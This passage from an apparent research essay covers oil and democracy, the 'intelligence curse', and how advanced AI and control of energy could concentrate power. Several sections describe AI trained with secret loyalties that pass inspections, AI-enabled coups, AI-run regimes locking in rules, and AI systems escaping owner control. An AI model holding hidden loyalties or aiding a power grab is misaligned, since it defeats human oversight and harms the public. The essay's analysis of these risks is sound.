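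In his book, Mitchell looks for a remedy in debates about nature and technology that ordinary citizens can join. Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, objects that this is only carbon democracy in another form, and that Mitchell cannot imagine any political life beyond it. The historian Bob Johnson asks what choke points ordinary people still have in an age of surface mines and mile-long coal trains (Johnson (2022), in *Forum on Carbon Democracy Part 2*). The growth of AI might create some for a while, because data centres need electricians, turbine mechanics and chip-factory staff, who would be hard to replace until robots could do their jobs.

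### Does oil help rulers ignore their people?

Mitchell complains that most researchers on oil and democracy study only the money governments receive and ignore how oil is produced and transported. But the effect of the money is much easier to test, and researchers have been testing it for decades.

A *rentier state* is funded by rents, typically from oil, rather than by taxes on its people's work. A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools and roads, because more productive workers pay more tax, and taxpayers tend to ask what they get for their money. By contrast, a government that sells oil abroad can keep taxes low, buy off its critics and pay for a large police force. The *resource curse* is the broader claim that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth, more poverty or worse government than others.

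The political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known early test in 2001, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and fitted an equation of roughly this form:

democracy now = a + b × (oil exports as a share of the economy five years ago) + c × (democracy five years ago) + other factors

The other factors included income and the share of Muslims in the population. Ross found that b was negative, and not only because of the Middle East. He also found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending, better-funded security forces, and slower movement of people into industrial and service jobs, where they might have organised.

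Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) thought that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with other lasting differences between countries. Suppose a kingdom scores 2 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while a republic without oil always scores 8. Comparing the two would suggest that oil lowers a country's score by 6 points, even though the kingdom's score didn't change when it found oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed 168 countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800. An oil country's score could also stay the same while its neighbours became democracies, so they compared changes in oil countries with changes in countries in the same region that had little oil or mineral income. They found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

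Ross answers in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that foreign companies controlled most of the oil in poorer countries until the 1970s and kept much of the profit, but then governments nationalised the oil and received more of the money. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found that after that date, dictatorships with more oil were less likely to become democracies. Kevin Tsui (2011) looked at oil discoveries instead of exports. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after thirty years.

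Anar Ahmadov (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil and democracy were negatively linked on average, though the link varied a good deal between regions. Menaldo still argues that causation partly runs the other way, because weak governments that cannot collect taxes turn to drilling. On balance, oil money seems to have helped existing autocrats stay in office since about 1980, but there is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships.

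### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Oman

When Norwegians found oil in 1969, their country had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and a press that watched them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, credit these institutions with ensuring that the oil money benefited everyone. They put Norway's oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

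Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship when large-scale oil production began in the 1990s. President Teodoro Obiang had overthrown his uncle in a 1979 coup, and his small circle has kept most of the oil proceeds. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare the country with Oman. Both states received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. By 2010 Oman had cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births to 9, while the figure in Equatorial Guinea was still 109.

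Oman was not a democracy either, so good institutions cannot be the whole explanation. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats share oil money when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s, which is partly why his people gained schools and clinics.

Norway also depends only partly on oil, which provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, according to Drago and Laine. Norwegian governments therefore still need people to work and pay taxes. Nobody knows whether Norway's institutions would have held up as well if the state had needed nothing from its taxpayers.

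### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that advanced AI would give every government and large company the incentives of an oil state. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that did all the work would remove the first reason and could weaken the second.

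Suppose that keeping one person educated and healthy costs the state $5,000 a year and adds $20,000 a year to what she produces. With a tax rate of 30 percent, the treasury gets back:

0.30 × $20,000 = $6,000

The state gains $1,000 even if nobody in government cares about her. If AI does her job so cheaply that her education and health add only $2,000, the treasury gets back $600. The government will keep paying only if it has other reasons worth at least $4,400 a year.

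Drago and Laine write that people might still want human teachers, but governments would have lost their reason to fund schools. They expect competition between states to make matters worse, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that didn't. They also think this curse would be stronger than the one that comes with oil. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries because demand for its oil may not last, but AI would keep improving.

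Rulers may still be able to afford to support their people even if doing so brings no return. A net cost of $4,400 per person would take 44% of revenue for a government that collects $10,000 per person, but less than 0.5% for one that collects $1 million. The intelligence curse therefore gives a good reason to expect that rulers would stop gaining from their people's welfare, but a weaker reason to expect that they would let people starve. Whether they would do so depends on how strong their other motives are, which we can't infer from labour market incentives.

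Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives. They suggest treating it as a warning sign when a state's revenue comes to resemble that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Because the list includes one of the best-governed countries and one of the poorest, the sign would show that a government had become less dependent on its people, but not how it was treating them.

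### How far does the comparison with oil hold?

| What rulers need | Coal economy around 1900 | Oil state | State with advanced AI (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To produce energy | A large, organised workforce | A small workforce, often foreign | Few people or none |
| To raise revenue | Taxes on people's work and spending | Oil sales, mostly abroad | Profits of AI firms, or taxes on them |
| To stay in office | Soldiers, police and officials | Soldiers, police and officials | Possibly machines |

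Even oil states need many workers. In Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who work in construction and nursing and run much of the gas industry. Their work has given them very little political power, because employers can replace them and the state can send them home. When Saudi oilfield workers held a general strike in 1956, the authorities imprisoned or deported its leaders. Slaves and serfs did most of the work in many earlier societies and had even fewer rights.

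People gain leverage from being needed only if they can refuse together and rulers cannot easily do without them. One worry is that AI could weaken all workers without permanently replacing every one. It would only have to keep power stations and ports running, perhaps badly, until a strike collapsed. Britain used stockpiled coal to keep its power stations running through a year-long strike, and software that can run a grid would not run out as a stockpile does.

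The last row of the table matters most. An oil-rich dictator still needs men who will fire on a crowd. In February 1979 the commanders of Iran's army declared it neutral, and the government that the Shah had left behind fell the same day. Machines that obeyed orders would not desert or change sides, and they would have no relatives in the crowd. They might also be able to detect a revolt before it began. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that local governments in China buy more facial recognition technology after unrest and that unrest then falls. This is one of the few measurements in the debate, but it concerns cameras that help human police rather than machines that replace them.

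In another respect, AI may be less dangerous than oil. If Ross is right that the trouble with oil began when rulers took over the income, it helps that the profits from AI have so far gone to private companies. Companies can still use their wealth to buy influence, but a president cannot simply spend it on his guards. That protection would disappear if either the state or the companies took control of the other.

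### Could a small group seize a state?

Large undertakings have always needed many people, and some of them might object. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. A group with enough AI labour could act without persuading anyone, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out. (80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on their careers.)

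In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three conditions that would make a coup easier. AI systems in the army and civil service might be loyal to a particular leader rather than to the law. Someone might train *secret loyalties* into them, so that they passed every inspection but obeyed that person at a critical moment. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion or hacking. A president could exploit the first condition, while the other two might also help the head of an AI company.

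An AI secretly loyal to its maker might pass that loyalty on if developers use it to build the next generation. 80,000 Hours adds that a coup may not need a large force. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, because the plotters persuaded other troops to stay in barracks. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies have good reason to be careful about weapons that might obey the wrong person. Plotters who suspected that the AI was misaligned would also have to worry that it might turn on them.

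It is unclear whether automated armies would make coups more likely. Drago and Laine note that automation would help plotters by reducing the number of people who must go along with an order, but that programmers could also write limits on the use of force into the machines' software, which would enforce them more reliably than human custom does. Robots would protect a constitution better than most soldiers if they refused every unlawful order, but much worse if they obeyed whoever held the password.

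Keeping control could be easier than taking it. In an automated economy, people would have no valuable work to withhold, so strikes would have no effect, and an uprising would face machines instead of soldiers. This is conjecture, since no army could yet stage a coup with machines alone.

### When the owners can strike

Carvalho, an Oxford economist, describes how a similar outcome could arise without a coup. He presents this as a *tail risk*, an unlikely event with very bad consequences, and acknowledges that AI might instead bring abundance.

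He starts with governments that badly need growth and fear falling behind a rival. They exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help to finance them, and protect them from competition and theft. Investors then lend to these companies more cheaply, and the cheap money lets them buy other businesses, including energy suppliers. Take a power station that earns $100 million a year indefinitely. To a utility that needs a return of 8 percent, it is worth:

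$100 million ÷ 0.08 = $1.25 billion

The station is worth $2 billion to an AI company that can raise money at 5 percent. The company can outbid the utility even if it runs the station no better.

It would also gain power over firms it didn't buy. A business that dismisses its staff and reorganises around AI cannot easily go back, so its supplier can raise the price until most of the profit is gone, which economists call a *hold-up problem*. A supplier could also refuse service. Carvalho imagines AI companies launching the equivalent of a national strike against a foreign country. The power to stop an economy, which Mitchell's miners had as workers, would then belong to the owners of the machines that replaced workers.

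Governments would lose income tax just as more people needed help, and would have to negotiate new taxes with the AI companies. Rich families might avoid even these. A family that now sells cars and buys food pays tax on its profits, the wages it pays and its shopping. If it instead used its factory to make robots that grew its food on its own land, it would sell nothing, and the state would have little to tax.

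The evidence that AI companies are absorbing the energy industry is weaker than it may seem. Carvalho mentions two deals, both of which give the companies a claim on energy without making them owners of the plants that supply it. Amazon bought a $650 million nuclear-powered data centre in Pennsylvania but not the reactor beside it, and Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a fusion plant that doesn't exist yet.

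The story also depends on AI staying expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho thought this became less likely when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. If anyone could run advanced AI at low cost, nobody could threaten a country by withholding it. But the rich would still need other people's work less, so he thought cheap AI would remove only part of the danger.

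### What control of energy would add

Control of energy would sometimes only duplicate the power that rulers get from controlling AI. A regime that already uses machines for policing gains little from another way to punish people, and cutting off a district's electricity also closes clinics and workshops that the regime may want open. If profits from AI already fund the government, rent from wind farms only adds to its revenue.

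AI stops working when its data centres lose power and their backup fuel runs out, so a parliament, a province or a rival company that held the power stations could bargain with the AI's owners. A group that took over both the AI and the power stations would no longer have to bargain. It would also need a great deal of energy if it wanted to build its own robots and weapons without the army's help.

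The group wouldn't have to own much of the supply outright. Carvalho describes an investor who buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor's share of the profits corresponds to an investment of:

(0.51 + 0.51² + 0.51³) × $100 billion ≈ $90 billion

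The investor can outvote everyone else in companies worth $300 billion. A public register that listed only direct owners would not show most of this control.

Control of energy also gives a ruling group power over people who don't use its AI. A farmer who has never used the group's software still needs diesel, and a pensioner still needs heating. If AI became cheap while energy stayed scarce, energy could matter more than AI. A group that had lost its lead in AI might then keep its political power by owning the grid, but only if people couldn't get electricity elsewhere. When Russia cut off Europe's gas, Europeans could turn to other suppliers.

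### Why rulers might still provide for people

Democracies already spend heavily on people who don't work. Public pensions cost rich countries around 8 percent of national income on average, and politicians are usually afraid to cut them. Pensioners are not a perfect comparison for people replaced by AI, because they once worked and their children still pay taxes. But pensions are still a serious problem for any theory that governments look after people only for their labour. Drago and Laine count votes among the reasons that people matter to rulers, so their argument also depends on elections losing force.

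Elections could lose their influence without anyone abolishing them. 80,000 Hours suggests that events might move too fast for a vote every few years to matter much, and that AI-assisted lobbying and false information might distort what voters know. The evidence from oil is more encouraging. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. However, no democracy has yet faced new resource wealth when its rulers also had an army of machines.

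Competition among the powerful could help the public too. Most politicians, generals and executives would lose their own positions if one group took everything, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it. Rival factions might also seek public support, and Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on such rivalries. These rivalries would help most while the factions still needed something from the public. Once machines generated the revenue and did the fighting, the faction with the most voters might still lose to one with more data centres.

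Rulers also have motives other than tax revenue. They may be religious, patriotic or fond of the place where they grew up, and some want people to admire them. 80,000 Hours notes that a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to jail critics, although cruelty and fanaticism would remain. Carvalho expects sympathy to fade as the rich live apart from everyone else with machines to serve them. Distance probably does weaken sympathy, but people also give money to strangers on other continents, and an owner of advanced AI could feed their own population very cheaply. However, a ruler's successor may not share their goodwill.

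Solar panels protect people in a different way, because no small group can easily take over millions of roofs. A household's panels might produce 700 watts on average over a year. The lowest estimate of what four people need for a decent life is 1,940 watts, and much of that goes to farms, factories, hospitals and waterworks, which rooftop panels don't supply. With a battery and some sun, panels can keep the fridge and the lights on, but the family would still depend on whoever ran the rest.

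Solar panels also give their owners little influence over anyone else. Mitchell observes that the dispersed energy sources people used before coal never let workers threaten a country as coal miners did. Peasants who lived on their own firewood and crops could be hard to starve out, but they couldn't bring a city to a halt. Similarly, a village with its own solar panels could keep its electricity during a dispute with the government, but it would put little pressure on the government by no longer buying power.

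## Could an early lead in energy and resources become permanent?

A government or company that controlled both AI and the energy supply could still lose them. Britain's coal miners helped bring down a prime minister, but little more than a decade later they lost a year-long strike. Ruling families have lost power through defeat in war or the lack of an heir. An early lead is much more dangerous if it results in *lock-in*, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse.

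### How reactors and coal became entrenched

Energy systems can become locked into one technology without anyone planning it. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this happens with technologies that have *increasing returns*, meaning they become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose electricity companies choose, one after another, between two kinds of nuclear reactor. Half of the companies value a water-cooled reactor at 10 and a gas-cooled one at 6, and the other half value them the other way round. Each reactor already built adds 1 to the value of its kind, because parts get cheaper and more engineers know how to run it. Once water cooling is five reactors ahead, even a company that prefers gas cooling does better with water (6 + 5 against 10), so every company buys it from then on. If the companies arrive in random order, one kind will eventually get five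 reactors ahead, but which one depends on chance.

Water-cooled nuclear reactors gained an early lead in civilian power stations because the US Navy chose water cooling for its submarines, and they never lost that lead. Some engineers thought gas cooling might have turned out better if it had received as much development.

In 2000, Gregory Unruh described a larger case, which he called *carbon lock-in*. Cars need roads and petrol stations. Once these exist, towns spread out, people need cars to get to work, and governments write planning rules and taxes around driving. Oil companies, mechanics and motorists then have reasons to defend the arrangement. The equipment, rules and interests keep one another in place, so a cleaner engine has to compete with all of them, not just with the old engine.

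These systems do change. Coal generated about 40 percent of Britain's electricity in 2012 and none after the last coal-fired station closed in September 2024. A carbon tax and pollution limits made old stations unprofitable, gas and wind replaced them, and few miners remained to oppose the change. Increasing returns also helped newer energy sources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. Coal lost its position because power stations wore out, voters and officials changed their minds, and people elsewhere developed something better. A lead built on advanced AI would be more durable if it prevented such changes.

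### Machines that build machines

Today a new factory needs human workers. If robots could do every job in mining, building and manufacturing, factories could make their own workforce. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines the growth this might cause. In its full form, this growth requires a *self-sufficient AI economy*, in which AI systems and machines can maintain and expand their own energy, chips and factories without human labour.

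How fast a machine economy can grow depends on what it takes to build the machines. Suppose that building a robot takes half a year of one robot's work and a fifth of a generator's yearly output, while building a generator takes a full year of one robot's work and three-fifths of a generator's yearly output. Two robots and one generator can build two more robots and one more generator in a year, so this economy doubles every year. If generators took twice as much robot work to build, the fastest steady growth would fall only from 100 percent to 84 percent a year.

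Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving did the same kind of calculation for a whole country in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the buildings and equipment each one uses. He calculated how fast all the industries could expand together if robots and chips replaced human workers, and found that physical output would double roughly every year. The world economy has taken about 20 years to double, on average, since the middle of the last century.

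| Case | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Automated industry, US methods of 2017 | about 1 year | Binder's model |
| The same, allowing for construction time | well under 2 years | Binder's model |
| The same, without fossil fuels | nearer 2 years than 1 | Binder's model |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months | Binder's model |
| Factories that copy themselves in 2 years, with three-quarters assigned to copying | about 2.5 years | Illustration by MacAskill and Moorhouse |
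| Peak growth with much better technology | days or weeks | MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison with living things |

The last row is the most speculative. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight in under a week, so it is physically possible for complicated machinery to copy itself that fast. But the comparison is imperfect, because a robot factory has to start from ore, while fruit flies grow from ready-made food.

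Growth starts slowly even in Binder's model, because the first machines have to be built before they can make more. In his simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The prices of physical goods rise at first because investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so those first years could be the worst for people who are short of energy.

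### Gears, copper and chip machines

Actual robot production is small but growing fast. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025 and that production is doubling every six months. Epoch AI expects trouble with high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, exact movement. Present suppliers could support roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, which production would reach in two and a half years at its current growth rate. Epoch AI expects suppliers to expand, but in Binder's model, factories make tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of the start.

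Minerals might also run short. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar panels would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times what geologists think all deposits contain, including undiscovered ones. But they argue that ordinary rock holds far more copper and that engineers could learn to use less of the metal. Binder points out that mining is only about 1 percent of economic output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth.

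That is a good answer for expensive inputs but a weaker one for missing inputs. The tables measure purchases in dollars, and a part that accounts for a tiny share of spending can still stop production if nobody else makes it. ASML in the Netherlands, for example, is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Binder's figure is best understood as a limit on how fast an economy could grow once it can make everything it needs. His model deals with the time needed to reach that point only by assuming that AI can already do all the work.

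Fast growth would also give governments a reason to share less with their people. An economy that doubles every year when it reinvests everything would grow by 50 percent a year if half its output went to people. After ten years, it would be 1,024 times its original size with full reinvestment and about 58 times with half. A government that gave its people nothing would then have about 18 times the industry of one that started at the same size and shared half. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian countries could overtake democracies in this way. People in the country that shared would still be much richer than before, as long as the other country left them alone.

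### Rules that outlast their makers

A dominant group could still lose its lead through mistakes, internal quarrels or the deaths of its members. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, ageing and death, and changes in technology or society among the things that have ended stable regimes. It argues that AI could remove most such causes, because an institution run by AI could keep an exact record of its founders' aims, act on it competently, and stop anyone from interfering. Its summary claims that such institutions could last for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years".

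Keeping the record is the easiest part. Suppose each stored copy of a document has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of getting a particular binary digit wrong. If nine copies are corrected each year by majority vote, the majority will have that digit wrong about once in eight trillion years. This estimate assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover an intruder who alters them all at once.

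Making machines act on the record for so long is much harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. The copies would not grow old or change sides. But they would know nothing about events since the regime saved the original, and an order to "protect the nation's energy supply" might mean something quite different after the nation had moved into space. Copies that learned about the new situation might change their views. If they didn't learn about it, a rival with newer systems could defeat them.

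Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in of this kind would be technically feasible, not that it will happen. Before their report appeared, Holden Karnofsky had relied on lock-in to argue that this century may be the most important ever, and he listed it as one of the argument's weakest points in *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes. The report addresses part of his concern by explaining how each step could work. It can't provide evidence that a loyal AI stays loyal for even ten years, because nobody has yet been able to run one for that long. A regime without rivals has little need to update its machines, so much depends on whether one country or company could get far ahead of all the others.

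### Outgrowing everyone else

Suppose a country with 20 percent of the world's output starts to grow by 30 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. Davidson (2021), in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, used 30 percent as his threshold for explosive growth. At the start, the country has a quarter as much output as all the others combined, and each year that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. The country draws level when:

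0.25 × 1.26ᵗ = 1, so t ≈ 6 years

After about 15 years, the leader produces nine times as much as everyone else combined, or 90 percent of world output. By then everyone else is more than 50 percent richer than at the start, and there have been no invasions. They might still lose access to energy if the leader wanted their coal or farmland and could pay almost any price for them.

The result is very sensitive to how the others respond:

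| Growth in the rest of the world | Years until the leader has half | Years until the leader has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 6 | 15 |
| 15% a year | 11 | 29 |
| 3% for five years, then 30% | Never; its share stops at 44% | Never |

In the last row, the others only have to copy the leader after five years. If they grew slightly faster than the leader, as countries that adopt existing technology often have, the leader's share would fall again.

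Davidson considers a less forgiving kind of growth in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). More output buys more robots and research, which could make growth itself speed up. In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, Y:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

If two countries have outputs of 1.2 and 1, and k is 0.05 for both, they start by growing at 6 and 5 percent a year. After ten years their outputs are 3 and 2. After 15 years they are 12 and 4, and a year later they are 30 and 5, even though the larger country started only 20 percent ahead. The formula gives the larger country infinite output before the end of the 17th year, so no real economy could follow it for long. The example shows only that copying the leader's technology at the start wouldn't always be enough to keep up.

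### Trading, copying and fighting back

Both calculations assume that countries don't trade, but most of Davidson's essay is about what happens when they do. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, and a larger trading group outgrows a smaller one. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest by cutting itself off. Davidson thinks an AI leader might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

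No country could now cut off foreign trade without a large economic loss. The United States, for example, would have to reinvent the chip-making machines it buys from the Netherlands. Davidson considers a case in which every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in under two years and might think the loss worth it. This argument applies only once the industrial explosion has begun. Before then, other countries could slow the leader by withholding parts it needs, much as Russia once had leverage over Europe because it supplied Europe's gas.

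The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries could copy the leader. The leader has to discover everything itself, while the others can take apart its robots, hire away its engineers or steal its files. The leader's own companies would also help them. An American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson expects that only a tightly coordinated effort would do so, perhaps by a small group that had seized the government, or by allies who wanted to outgrow authoritarian states economically.

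A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks would nearly stop once AI did all the research, since no human would know the secrets and none of the researchers could be human spies. That would protect research better than products, because rivals could still take apart a robot sold abroad, and seeing that something works is enough to know it's worth trying.

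Members of a winning group would also have to fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the other 25. People who expect this might refuse to help exclude the first 49. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a group together, and a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away.

His essay deliberately leaves out military intervention, which is the largest gap in the case for peaceful dominance. In the 15-year example, other governments would watch their share of world output fall from 80 percent to 10. Several of them have nuclear weapons, and they might attack early or threaten to, since data centres and power stations are large buildings in known places. But the leader might be able to defend itself well before it reached 90 percent. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that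 doubles yearly means four times the production. Nobody can say whether an attack or an adequate defence would come first, so a leader that intended to outgrow the world without a war might still face one.

A company would face even worse odds. Davidson imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If rivals will catch up in nine months, the company has to double its equipment every month to overtake everyone else in time, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson first expected each doubling to take closer to a year, though he later called monthly doubling more plausible if AI had already improved itself a great deal. The company's own government would also have to choose not to intervene.

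### Claims in space

A leader whose technology stops improving would eventually lose its advantage as others caught up. To stay ahead, it would have to use that advantage to gain something others can't copy, such as land. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better weapons, and is still powerful largely because of that land. They suggest that a leader in AI might buy up the best sites for power stations, or build solar farms on the high seas. The largest unclaimed supply of energy is in space, since almost none of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

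Under Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, space and celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation", whether by declaring sovereignty, by occupation or by any other means. But several countries distinguish between owning a celestial body and owning what is extracted from it. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids or the Moon, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Under these laws, a company can extract everything useful from an asteroid without owning the asteroid itself.

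The distinction is hard to apply to sunlight, because a solar collector uses nothing up and needs no claim to the space it occupies. Under the treaty, a country keeps jurisdiction over the objects it launches. Other countries must show "due regard" for its interests and consult before doing anything that might harmfully interfere with its activities. An operator that filled the best orbits around the Sun with collectors could say that it had claimed none of them. Other countries could reply that this is appropriation "by any other means". However, no court could force the operator to appear, and a country may leave the treaty on a year's notice.

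Companies are planning for computing in orbit, where some satellites can stay in nearly constant sunlight. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia AI chip in November 2025, and Google announced that month that it would launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. If each drew 100 kilowatts, together they would use 100 gigawatts, nearly twice the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025. Launch costs and the difficulty of shedding heat may prevent anything like this. Even a million satellites would use a negligible share of the Sun's light, but they could crowd the most useful orbits near Earth.

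In an essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a country with, say, 60 percent of world output could take over 90 percent of the solar system. Davidson leaves this open, but the answer depends heavily on how fast industry in space could copy itself. Suppose two countries are equally capable and one starts a year earlier. If their space industries double every year, the earlier country always has twice as much as the other, or two-thirds of the total. If they double every month, it has about 4,000 times as much, leaving almost nothing for the later country. At the slower speed, expanding into space would preserve a lead without adding much to it. That could still make a lead permanent when technology alone would have kept it for only a few decades.

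Spain is a counterexample to Russia. It claimed most of the Americas but had lost nearly all its mainland colonies there by 1825, because distant settlers developed interests of their own. Machines that stayed loyal to their makers would not rebel in this way, but their loyalty is an untested assumption, and a lasting claim in space depends on it just as a lasting regime on Earth does.

### Would today's shareholders keep their share?

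Even if no country or company got permanently ahead, the people who own capital when AI takes over most work might keep their lead over everyone else. Capital here means everything productive except labour, including power stations, robots and chips. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the owners' lead would keep growing.

In the past, they write, the rich could not accumulate machines without also helping workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers multiplied, the return on each one fell and the wages of people who could use them rose. Robots that work without people would end this. Nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, and owners who saved more would become much richer than the rest. If two families each start with $1 million and earn 20 percent a year, and one reinvests nine-tenths of its income while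 the other reinvests half, the first will be 33 times as rich after 50 years, and the second could not make up the difference by working.

Many people would start with almost no stake in producing chips or electricity. About 42 percent of Americans own no shares, and an ordinary house produces neither. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for American incomes could rise from 0.42 to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it, and the highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63. Poor countries would lose their best way to catch up, which is to give modern equipment to workers who have had little of it. Energy and minerals might help some of them, but foreigners already own much of the developing world's natural resources, including about half of South Africa's.

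Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the argument treats several separate questions as one, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued for nearly the opposite conclusion, that today's owners would lose their share and humanity as a whole would lose its share too.

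Millidge compares people who hope to live off AI's profits to Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the governments, but their capital was mostly land, and most of the growth that followed went to new firms they didn't own. Buying a little of everything wouldn't have solved this, because an outsider can't buy shares in a firm whose founder won't sell, or in one that nobody has heard of yet. Investors also know less about a business than its managers do, so if AI systems manage the fastest-growing firms, human owners might have trouble telling how much profit there is to collect.

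He adds that people's share must shrink unless they capture all of the new wealth. The size of the leak matters more than this suggests. Suppose people own everything at first, and that each time the economy doubles, some of the new wealth their capital produces goes to AI systems that keep it:

| Part of the new wealth that leaks | People's share after 10 doublings | After 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
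| 1% | 95% | 80% |
| 50% | 6% | about 3 parts in a million |

The world's energy use would have to double 44 times to equal the entire output of the Sun. If incumbents lost only 1 percent to others at each doubling, the loss would hardly matter. But Millidge thinks incumbents have usually captured less than half of new wealth. Even if people captured half at each doubling, they would end up with only about 3 millionths of the economy. That share of the Sun's output would still be about 60 million times the energy people use today. Millidge accepts that people might become far richer while losing their influence. They could lose that wealth too if the new owners stopped respecting their property.

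His comparison with the aristocracy leaves out how long aristocrats stayed rich. Around 1880, a century after the first factories, landowners still made up about half of Britain's very richest people, and the Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of central London. Owning scarce land protected some of them better than investing in the new economy would have.

The newcomers who overtook the landowners were people and could keep what they earned. Trammell and Patel expect new fortunes of this kind to disappear once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns. If an AI starts a successful company and its owner controls the AI both legally and in practice, all the profits go to the owner. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on AI systems that act independently and keep their earnings. He says that firms have little direct economic reason to build these, although he thinks some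 will eventually appear through mistakes, malice or a gradual loosening of control. The two sides mostly disagree about whether owners will keep control of their AI systems, and we can't learn that from share prices.

Neither outcome would protect someone who starts with nothing, and the first could last even after the original owners had died. Trammell and Patel expect more rich people to leave their money in trusts that limit what their heirs can spend, perhaps with AI trustees that nobody can persuade to bend the rules. American law requires many foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 30 percent a year and spent only this minimum would still double in size about every three years.

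## What arrangements could secure human access to energy?

If machines did nearly all the work, a person who owned no capital would need a claim on energy that didn't depend on wages. In 2018, Korinek named three ways to provide one. Governments could pay everyone a regular subsistence income, reserve some property for humans, or steer technology so that machines and people compete less for the same resources. Others have since proposed caps, taxes and public funds. Most of these arrangements already exist on a small scale for other reasons.

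### Money, kilowatt-hours or a share

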